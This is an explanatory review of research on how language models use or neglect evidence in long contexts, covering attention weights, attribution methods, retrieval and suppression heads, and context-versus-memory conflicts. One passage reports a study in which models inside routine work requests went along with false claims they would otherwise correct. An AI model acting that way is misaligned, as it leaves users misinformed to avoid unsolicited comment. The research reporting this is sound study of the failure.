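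Models still make mistakes when reasoning over long documents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 79% on a long-context reasoning test run by Artificial Analysis (2026), four points below its predecessor. Developers are reducing how much text a model has to attend to at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, the model can keep notes in the company's coding agent and search earlier parts of a session after the context fills up.

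### Length or competition?

*Context Rot*, a 2025 report from Chroma, a company that makes search databases for AI applications, tested 18 models and found them less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. The report popularized its title as a name for this general decline. Longer inputs usually contain more competing text as well, so it is hard to tell whether length itself causes the decline.

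In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) separates the effect of length from the effect of competing text. Each trial hides one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth in the context and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu fills the rest of the context with either neutral or competing filler, keeping the context's length and the sentence's position fixed. Neutral filler consists of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler consists of more sentences about secret codes, each with a noun drawn at random from a list of 51, so some give the river a different code.

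Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, answered 96 to 100% of the questions correctly with neutral filler at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but only 11 to 21% with competing filler. Three of the other four models were also almost perfect with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% at 2,048.

To connect this with attention, Liu chose the eight heads in each model that put the most weight on the evidence when there was no filler. a* is the average attention mass that these heads place on the evidence from the last token of the prompt. The loss is the fall in the log-probability of the correct code, in nats, compared with the prompt without filler. A loss of 0.69 nats means the probability has halved. The main analysis covers 126,473 trials at 512 to 2,048 tokens. In the table, R² is the share of the variance in loss that a straight-line fit explains, and a rival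 is a sentence that gives the same noun a different code.

| Model | Trials | R² of log(1/a*) | R² of log length | Mean loss without rivals | Mean loss with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.80 |
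| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 3.24 |

Attention on the evidence explains 35 to 58% of the variance, and log length explains 2 to 8%. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explains 32% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% on Llama-3.2-3B, while log length explains 2 to 3%. This comparison slightly understates the effect of length, because the lengths in each of these ranges differ by at most a factor of four. When Liu included SmolLM2 trials up to that model's limit of about 8,000 tokens, log length explained 18% and attention 45%.

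On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until a* falls to about 0.35 and then rises steeply, so attention to the evidence can fall to around half its usual level without harm. If the same threshold applied to the worked example, 10,000 fillers would do no damage (a* = 0.45), but three rivals would (a* = 0.24).

The 35 to 58% of variance that log(1/a*) explains comes mostly from contexts with rivals, which give the river more than one code and don't mark any as correct. In contexts without rivals, log(1/a*) explains only 2 to 10% of the variance, partly because the losses there are so small. Sentences about other nouns, which share the form of the evidence but don't contradict it, made almost no difference in the short contexts where Liu could isolate them.

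A model that split its probability evenly between two codes would lose 0.69 nats even if it overlooked neither. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with a single rival at 2,048 tokens, so ambiguity could account for about half of the loss. An answer that repeats a rival's code is also faithful to the context, which states that code. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models choose between conflicting statements than of why they depart from a text.

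Liu did not alter the attention weights and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal. The task is synthetic, and the models in this analysis have at most 3 billion parameters.

### Does length hurt without competition?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that seems to contradict Liu's. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

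A model that can recite the evidence on request may still not attend to it while solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore also masked the filler, keeping the evidence just as far from the question. Masked tokens get no attention weight and add nothing to the softmax denominator, so they can't compete with the evidence. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama still lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 50 points on a simple task of adding three numbers from a list. Mistral 7B lost between 7.9 and 34 points on the four tasks.

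Liu reproduced the effect on MMLU, where two other models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, but disputes the interpretation. On the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points of accuracy when neutral filler was masked, but none when the same filler was left visible. Masking creates a long gap in the position numbers, and models never see such gaps in training. The drop may therefore come from the gap rather than from length itself.

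This weakens the evidence from the masking experiment but doesn't rule out a length effect in reasoning. The essays in Du and colleagues' first experiment were ordinary visible prose, though they may have distracted the model. In another test, they put 30,000 tokens of blank space at the start and the evidence right next to the question, and Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu didn't test longer visible filler on MMLU.

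Larger models seem less affected. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of Du and colleagues' four tasks when the input included up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy barely changed in the pseudo-word experiment described earlier.

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't change the attention heads. The model first copies the relevant text from the long input, then solves the problem from a new, short prompt containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could evidently find the evidence in the long input but often failed to solve the problem directly from that input.

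## Does a high attention weight show that the text was used?

In Yinuo Liu's secret-code task, attention to the evidence predicted much of the model's loss, but Liu had picked the eight heads that attended to the evidence most. In general, attention weights are a much less reliable guide to what a model used. The usual check is to remove a sentence and see whether the output changes, as it should if the model used that sentence. Three papers from 2019 tested attention in similar ways, on models much simpler than today's, and disagreed about what the results meant.

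### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer. In these models, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted sum of those vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into an answer, such as whether a film review is positive.

They first ranked the words of each text in three ways: by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input) and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is removed). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the two agreed on just over two-thirds of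 pairs, compared with half by chance. On a set of newsgroup posts, τ was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other considerably better. Attention agreed more with gradients in a simpler model that processed each word separately, where τ was about 0.65 on film reviews.

Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste". A search found very different weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output. Across the classification datasets, searches often found weights that differed from the originals about as much as possible yet moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes. A few telltale words probably decide those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

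Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. In one type of model, 84 to 90% of decisions changed neither when they removed the highest weight nor when they removed a random one instead. They also removed weights one after another until the decision changed, ranking them by attention or by gradient. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

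Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the weak correlations but not by the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for replacement weights separately for each text, and a trained model might never produce those weights. An average film review in their data has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 vectors can lead to the same yes-or-no answer. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word the same weight, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

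They therefore trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than those from the text-by-text search. Then they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes every word on its own. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
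|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the substitute weights were far less useful than the originals, so the originals evidently contained information about which words matter. Substitutes are also harder to find in some settings. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports this for models that also learn to predict masked words, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to make the second-model method work on question answering and inference.

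Part of the dispute was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches what the model computed. A heat map of attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. This sense of "faithful" is separate from whether an output agrees with its context.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that these studies mostly used encoder models for classification. Their results carry over only partly to today's decoder models. A review full of complaints still looks negative if one is removed, but a summary of the Eiffel Tower article can get "Thursday" from only one sentence, so removing that sentence is much more likely to change the output. Decoders also mix information between words more. Jain and Wallace suspected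 that the recurrent network caused the weak correlations by spreading each word's information over other words' vectors. In a decoder, every attention layer repeats this mixing.

### What a weight leaves out

Within a single head, a token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its weight. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token of the prompt and 0.2 to "Thursday":

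| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Thursday" | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

"Thursday" has a quarter of the first token's weight but contributes three times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several repairs for raw attention weights, including one by Kobayashi and colleagues from 2020 that takes this length into account. The norm-weighted score of token j is

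‖a_j v_j W‖ = a_j ‖v_j W‖

where a_j is the weight, v_j the value vector and W the matrix that converts the head's result back to full length. The score still ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may have no bearing on the choice between "Thursday" and "Tuesday".

Different attention weights can give exactly the same output. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both produce 2. In a real head with n tokens, a change to the weights must keep all d numbers of the output vector the same, and the weights must still add up to 1. These are d + 1 conditions on n weights, so at least n − d − 1 independent changes leave the output the same. For 4,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 numbers, that is at least 3,871 changes. Brunner and colleagues (2020) address this by removing the part of the weights that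 has no effect on the output.

The first token in the table behaves like a typical attention sink, with a high weight and a small contribution. But some sinks carry information. *AgentWatcher* (2026) cites findings that transformers use delimiters such as full stops to collect information about a stretch of text and pass it to later tokens. These delimiters also draw disproportionate weight. A weight of 0.8 on a full stop could therefore mean that the head used almost no information, or that it used information from the whole preceding sentence.

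### Indirect routes

If a full stop carries the content of a sentence, the weights on the sentence's own words understate the sentence's influence. Attention rollout is meant to include such indirect routes by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Suppose that in one layer the question mark of a user's question puts 0.6 of its weight on the article, and in the next layer the final position puts 0.7 on the question mark and 0.05 on the article. The route through the question mark then adds 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the direct weight of 0.05.

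Rollout also allows for the residual stream. It averages each layer's attention matrix A over the heads and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the old vector that each position keeps:

R = (½A_L + ½I) ⋯ (½A_2 + ½I)(½A_1 + ½I)

The last row of the "lift failed so" table on position bias is a rollout over two layers. Rollout leaves out value vectors and feed-forward layers, so it doesn't account for what information passes along each route. It also tends to favour early tokens because of causal masking.

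A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each token to the answer. *RIFT* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. A ranking that simply follows token order doesn't show which passage the model used.

*RIFT* instead scores each token by its single easiest route to the answer, and compares the scores with the effect of replacing that token with a random one. On 576 prompts from four models, the scores' average rank correlation with those effects was 0.23 to 0.88 higher than that of rollout, attention flow or distance from the answer. The scores agreed with the effects 77 to 96% as well as the effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed with each other. Attention weights therefore contain a good deal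 of information about which tokens influence the answer, even if the older ways of combining them lose most of it.

Later layers can undo what a head contributes. If a head adds 2 to the score of "Thursday", a later feed-forward layer can subtract 2.5. Removal experiments have a similar difficulty because later components can compensate for one that researchers have removed, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. When two components do the same job, removing just one has little effect, even though removing both would have a large effect.

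### Blocking attention to chosen tokens

Researchers can also block attention to some tokens and measure how the output changes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out the calculation. The weights on the blocked tokens B become zero, the other weights grow in proportion, and the head's output becomes

(Σ a_j v_j over tokens outside B) / (1 − Σ a_j over tokens in B)

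In the "lift failed so" example, blocking "lift" raises the weight of "failed" from 0.245 to 0.731 and the weight of "so" from 0.090 to 0.269. The output changes from (2.09, 0.58) to (0.27, 1.73). Part of that change comes from removing "lift" and part from the extra weight on the other two tokens.

If the block applies only to the final position, information from the article can still reach the answer through another position, such as the question mark. A thorough test stops every later position from attending to the article in every layer. *Jevidence* (2026) notes that even this isn't enough in certain Qwen models, because their linear-attention layers have no attention weights to block, so a token hidden in the other layers would still influence the output. Blocking also leaves a gap in the position numbers, which was Liu's objection to the masking experiment by Du and colleagues.

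### Removing sentences from the context

Deleting the text itself avoids both problems. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use deletion to find which sentences of a context led a model to write a particular statement:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the statement. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
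3. Fit the equation ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ w_i v_i, where v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not.
4. Take w_i as the score of sentence i.

If the statement about Thursday has a probability of 0.1 without the article's closing sentence and 0.9 with it, the statement's log-odds rise from −2.2 to 2.2, so the closing sentence's score is about 4.4. The fitting method pushes most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

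Deleting random subsets of sentences can detect redundant evidence that deleting one sentence at a time misses. Suppose two sentences both give the reopening day and either is enough. Deleting only one changes nothing, so both score zero under leave-one-out. Random deletion sometimes removes both, so each sentence gets half of the total effect.

The scores identify the text that caused a statement, which may not be text that supports it. If a model misreads the closing sentence and writes "Tuesday", that sentence should still get a high score. If the model writes "completed in 1889" from memory, no sentence should get a high score. The method has more trouble when the context and memory agree. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four well-known attribution methods on material that the model had learned in training. The scores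 were unreliable, and adapted versions of the methods could not separate context from memory either.

When ContextCite scores a statement, it keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. Suppose a model writes that the tower will reopen on Thursday, then adds that this is three days after it closed. The second statement may depend on the article only through the first, so deleting the article's last sentence might hardly change the second statement's probability. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by estimating how much each token influences every later one and adding up the influence along the routes from the prompt to the answer.

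Deletion can also be used to judge attention scores. For each random deletion, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues add up the scores of the remaining sentences, and compute the rank correlation between those sums and the actual probabilities. They call this correlation the linear datamodeling score. A simple average of the attention weights over all heads and layers came close to ContextCite on Meta's Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Deletions are therefore needed to find out whether a given way of reading attention works for a particular model.

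### Learning which heads to rely on

Averaging attention weights across heads can fail to show which text the model used, because heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reports the distance of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gives high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the passage. Two other heads attend to unrelated words, and the average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

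Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), keeps the heads separate and learns a coefficient for each. The score of a piece of text s is

score(s) = Σ θ_h · Attn_h(s)

where θ_h is the coefficient of head h and Attn_h(s) is the attention mass that the head places on s, averaged over the tokens of the generated statement. The sum runs over every head in every layer. Training starts from equal coefficients, which is the same as plain averaging. It then adjusts them so that the scores predict how random removals change the probability of the statement. With 2,000 training examples and 32 removals each, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, a new statement needs no removals at all.

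On four summarization and question-answering datasets, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as a ContextCite-style fit that used many removals for each example. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, although plain averaging did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained on the specific task. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used the scores to shorten the context for HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two passages. The models answered better when given only the highest-scoring passages. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images.

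Attention weights therefore predict the effects of removing text fairly well if researchers first use removals to learn which heads to rely on. The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread through all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers can't just pick the same layers in every model.

The scores still leave out interactions between input tokens. Another limitation is that heads gather information for every likely next token, including ones the model does not output. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to text relevant to both. So a head could attend to "Thursday" while the model outputs "Tuesday".

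### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

The best-documented examples of this come from vision-language models, which turn each patch of an image into a token and process these tokens together with the text. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several model families, including LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL, on images where people had marked the region containing the answer to a question. In the deeper layers, the marked region received much more attention per token than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. They suggest that language patterns from training sometimes override the image, but they did not test this.

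*Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on something closer to an ordinary document, HotpotQA passages converted into page images. From the middle layers on, all four models attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the page, whether or not they answered correctly. Two gave the evidence slightly less attention when they were wrong.

In a second experiment, Zeng, Wang and colleagues printed the evidence at one and a half times the normal size and asked Qwen3-VL-8B 1,000 questions. Its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Enlargement turned 21.9% of all the answers from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong, which the researchers describe as a ratio of about four to one. The ratio is that high partly because most of the answers were wrong to begin with. Enlargement corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong.

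Zeng, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models find the evidence but often fail to use it. However, larger type also makes words easier to read and spreads them over more patches, which may increase their attention mass. The experiment can't separate these effects.

The vision studies are limited evidence about text. A vision encoder may blur a word before the language model receives it, so a head can attend to the right patch but get a poor representation of it, whereas a text-only model receives the exact tokens. The main comparisons in both studies also average attention over heads, the measure that failed on Phi-3-mini. The studies do show that attention to the evidence is not enough for a correct answer in these models. The same could easily happen with text, because the language model inside a vision-language model combines attention and feed-forward layers in the same way as a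 text-only model, but we can't tell from these studies how often it does.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, describe a related pattern in text alone. They gave eight models 300 false claims, first by themselves and then inside a routine work request that discouraged unsolicited comments. Inside a request, each model failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the claims it had corrected when they appeared by themselves.

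Chen, Lin and colleagues compared attention in Qwen3.5-9B across 134 pairs of prompts where the model corrected the claim in one and went along with it in the other. When the model went along with the claim, its attention to the claim was about 0.6 times as high in the early layers as when it corrected it, but 2 to 2.3 times as high in the late layers. They infer that the request diverts attention in the early layers, and that the response is already determined by the time attention returns to the claim.

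But the two prompts differ in other ways. The work request adds text that competes for attention, which could by itself explain the lower share in the early layers. The higher share in the late layers may reflect copying, since a model that goes along with a claim often has to repeat its words. In this experiment, high late-layer attention may therefore indicate that the model was using the text it should have corrected.

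## Which parts of the model carry the context into the answer, and what overrides them?

When a model attends to the evidence and still answers wrongly, it loses the evidence somewhere between the attention weights and the output. To find where, researchers have switched off individual attention heads and feed-forward layers and recorded how the answer changes. Most use questions where the context and the model's memory disagree, because the answer then shows which one the model followed.

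### One question, layer by layer

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, prompts such as a statement that the capital of France is Rome, followed by a question about France's capital. They used only countries whose capitals the model could already name, so the answer "Paris" indicates that it used its memory, and "Rome" indicates that it used the context.

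They first switched off the attention or feed-forward outputs for one group of words at a time, in about five neighbouring layers. In the early layers, the feed-forward outputs mattered most, probably because they add stored information to the vectors of words such as "France". In the middle and late layers, what mattered most was attention at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

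They then blocked the last position's attention to different parts of the prompt. The results suggest that this position first receives the relation in the question ("capital of"), then the country, and only later a candidate answer. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the context sentence made it less likely.

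Remembered facts therefore pass through attention too. The early feed-forward layers apparently attach them to "France", and later heads move them to the last position. This is a problem for using attention mass to measure how much a model relies on the context. "France" is part of the context sentence, so weight on it counts as attention to the context even when it brings in the remembered "Paris".

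Jin and colleagues also tried two context sentences, one naming the true capital and the other a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and blocking attention indicated that it now copied this answer from the text instead of recalling it.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do the copying. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. A head scores a hit when the model generates a token from the needle and the head's highest weight is on that same token in the needle. The retrieval score of head h is

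score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens on which the head scored a hit. A head that scores hits on 9 of 10 tokens gets 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head.

In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73% had no hits. Chat and long-context versions of a model had largely the same retrieval heads as the original, so the heads probably form during pretraining. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses needle tests to find retrieval heads.

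To test whether these heads matter, Wu and colleagues masked them and ran new needle tests. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. They also asked Mistral-7B-Instruct questions about recent news articles that it could not answer from memory. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

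The errors changed as more retrieval heads were masked. One needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With only the strongest heads masked, the model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads masked, it invented something else, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Losing retrieval heads can therefore cause omissions as well as false statements.

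In some failures without any masking, the model invented an answer while its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, an attention sink. This is some of the best support for the literal version of the attention hypothesis, because the heads that normally copy the evidence were attending elsewhere. In other failures, the retrieval heads attended to the wrong passage and the model copied from it, so the total attention on the context could look normal.

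The needle test is a limited guide to ordinary use. It counts only word-for-word copying, and it uses answers the model cannot have learned in training, so memory does not compete with the context.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues looked for heads that favour one source when both have an answer. They used path patching, which measures how much a single head contributes to the output while the other heads stay fixed:

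1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder, run the model again and record the new outputs.
3. Return to the original prompt and set every head to its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2. Measure how the prediction changes.

Holding the other heads fixed prevents them from reacting to the change and obscuring its effect. Suppose the original prompt gives "Rome" a probability of 0.60 and "Paris" 0.30, a margin of 0.30. If patching one head changes these to 0.45 and 0.40, the margin falls to 0.05 and the head gets a score of 0.25. The score is positive if the head supports the context's answer and negative if it works against it. Jin and colleagues call the heads that favour the context's answer context heads and those that favour the remembered answer memory heads. Both kinds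 are mostly in the middle and late layers.

They then set the output of the opposing heads to zero. Across eight models, this raised the average share of remembered answers on the capital-city prompts from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads they removed. They chose the heads using capital cities only, but removing them also affected other kinds of question. For Llama 2 7B, the percentages were:

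| Prompts | Context answers before | After removing heads that oppose the context | Remembered answers before | After removing heads that oppose memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one sentence | 53.7 | 97.4 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| Capitals, rewritten as a document | 4.0 | 73.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| Official languages | 80.3 | 99.9 | 18.8 | 73.7 |
| Countries | 46.8 | 94.7 | 52.9 | 76.9 |
| Continents | 69.1 | 99.4 | 30.9 | 90.5 |

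The second row shows how much the form of the context matters. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the one-sentence claims as short documents, Llama 2 almost stopped following them. Removing heads reversed most of this drop, so the model could still retrieve the false capitals from the longer text but normally answered from memory.

Removing heads had a much smaller effect on real search questions with five retrieved passages, improving the recall of correct answers by an average of 6.2%. Jin and colleagues did not measure how the removal affects the model's other abilities, and they note that the removed heads may have other functions.

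### Heads that suppress the context's answer

More attention to the context can also make a model less likely to follow it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the context's answer above the one it had learned in training in 96% of cases.

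To see how each part of the model contributes, they applied the model's final matrix directly to that part's output. This technique, the logit lens, gives the amount that the part adds to each token's logit, the score that the last softmax turns into a probability. For every attention or feed-forward block they computed

Δ = logit added to "Google" − logit added to "Apple"

The differences were almost always larger for attention blocks than for feed-forward blocks. Much of the competition between context and memory is therefore between attention heads, not simply between attention, which carries the context, and feed-forward layers, which carry memory.

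Two heads in the last layers accounted for about 70% of the heads' total support for "Apple". They put most of their attention on the word "Google" and supported "Apple" mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described one of these heads in detail. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, and it improves the model's predictions overall.

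When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight that the two heads gave to the context's answer by five, the share of answers that came from the model's memory rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, raised it from 30% to 50%. The models became less faithful because these heads attended *more* to the relevant word. Low attention weight in a retrieval head can lead the model to neglect the context, but in a suppression head it may help the model give the context's answer.

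In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found that its results depend heavily on the prompts. GPT-2 small had learned the fact tested in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The main results held after they removed the other prompts, but amplifying the two heads worked mostly for products such as the "Honda Aviator", whose names contain the remembered answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best comparable changes raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%.

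Rewording the second sentence as a question affected GPT-2 about as much as changing its heads did. It raised remembered answers from 5% to 50%, presumably because the model no longer had a repeated sentence to complete. When Dotsinski and colleagues also amplified the two heads, context answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but remembered answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. In the remaining cases the model predicted something else, so suppressing the context's answer evidently doesn't guarantee that the model recalls the right one.

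Suppression also partly explains how later parts of a model compensate when researchers switch off a head. If that head copied a word, the suppression heads have less to suppress, so they lower the word's logit less. In a task where GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the model's compensation for the missing heads to this effect.

### Entropy neurons

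Some feed-forward neurons may also suppress copying from the context. A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one row of the first matrix together with the matching row of the second. Entropy neurons are neurons in the last feed-forward layer that change the model's confidence in its prediction but have little effect on how it ranks tokens. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested them on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the model answers "Italy" if it copies from the context and "France" if it relies on memory.

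One experiment replaced the activity of each of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, with that neuron's average. The control did the same to 100 random sets of 12 other neurons. Replacing the entropy neurons' activity changed the source of the answer more often than doing so for almost any random set, and the changes were mostly towards copying from the context.

However, the changes were small, and most did not involve a remembered answer. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had given neither the context's answer nor the remembered one, 2.5% switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. Among prompts where it had answered from memory, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2%. The rates Tighidet and colleagues highlight for Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B are between 2% and 6.2%. Entropy neurons seem to make a slight difference in close cases, but they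 can't explain why a model rejects a document.

### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared steering models towards the context with steering them towards memory. They computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors when a sentence in the context was relevant to the question and when it was irrelevant. Adding a multiple of this difference to the residual stream steers the model towards copying or recall, depending on the multiple's sign.

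In Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, a strength of 3 was enough to induce copying when applied at the subject, the context's answer or the last position, and the output stayed fluent. Inducing recall took a strength of 30 and made the output less fluent. It worked only at the context's answer, where it reduced later attention to that answer and increased attention to the subject. By the last position, the model was apparently already set to use the context.

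"Easier" here refers to the strength and position of the steering, not its success rate. At those strengths, steering on the PopQA question set produced the remembered answer in up to 66% of cases and the copied answer in up to 34%. The prompt also included an instruction to copy an answer from the context if there was one, which may have made copying easier to induce. The three models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

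### Copying words that have nothing to do with the question

A model that readily copies from its context can still be unfaithful, because it may copy the wrong words. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a token a higher probability merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more likely as the answer to an unrelated question. Such words typically start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and including them in the prompt can multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

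Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by giving each head an on/off switch and training the switches so that the model favoured the correct answer over the distracting word with as few heads off as possible. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. With a distracting sentence in the prompt, the distracting word was on average the model's 38th most likely answer. Switching off the 36 heads moved it down to about 1,290th, fairly close to its rank of 1,757th without the sentence. The model's other abilities changed little.

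The distraction made a wrong word more probable, but the correct answer remained the most probable throughout this test. Entrainment should matter more when the model is unsure. It could contribute to errors such as "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", where a summary attaches a name from the article to the wrong description, but Niu and colleagues did not test summaries.

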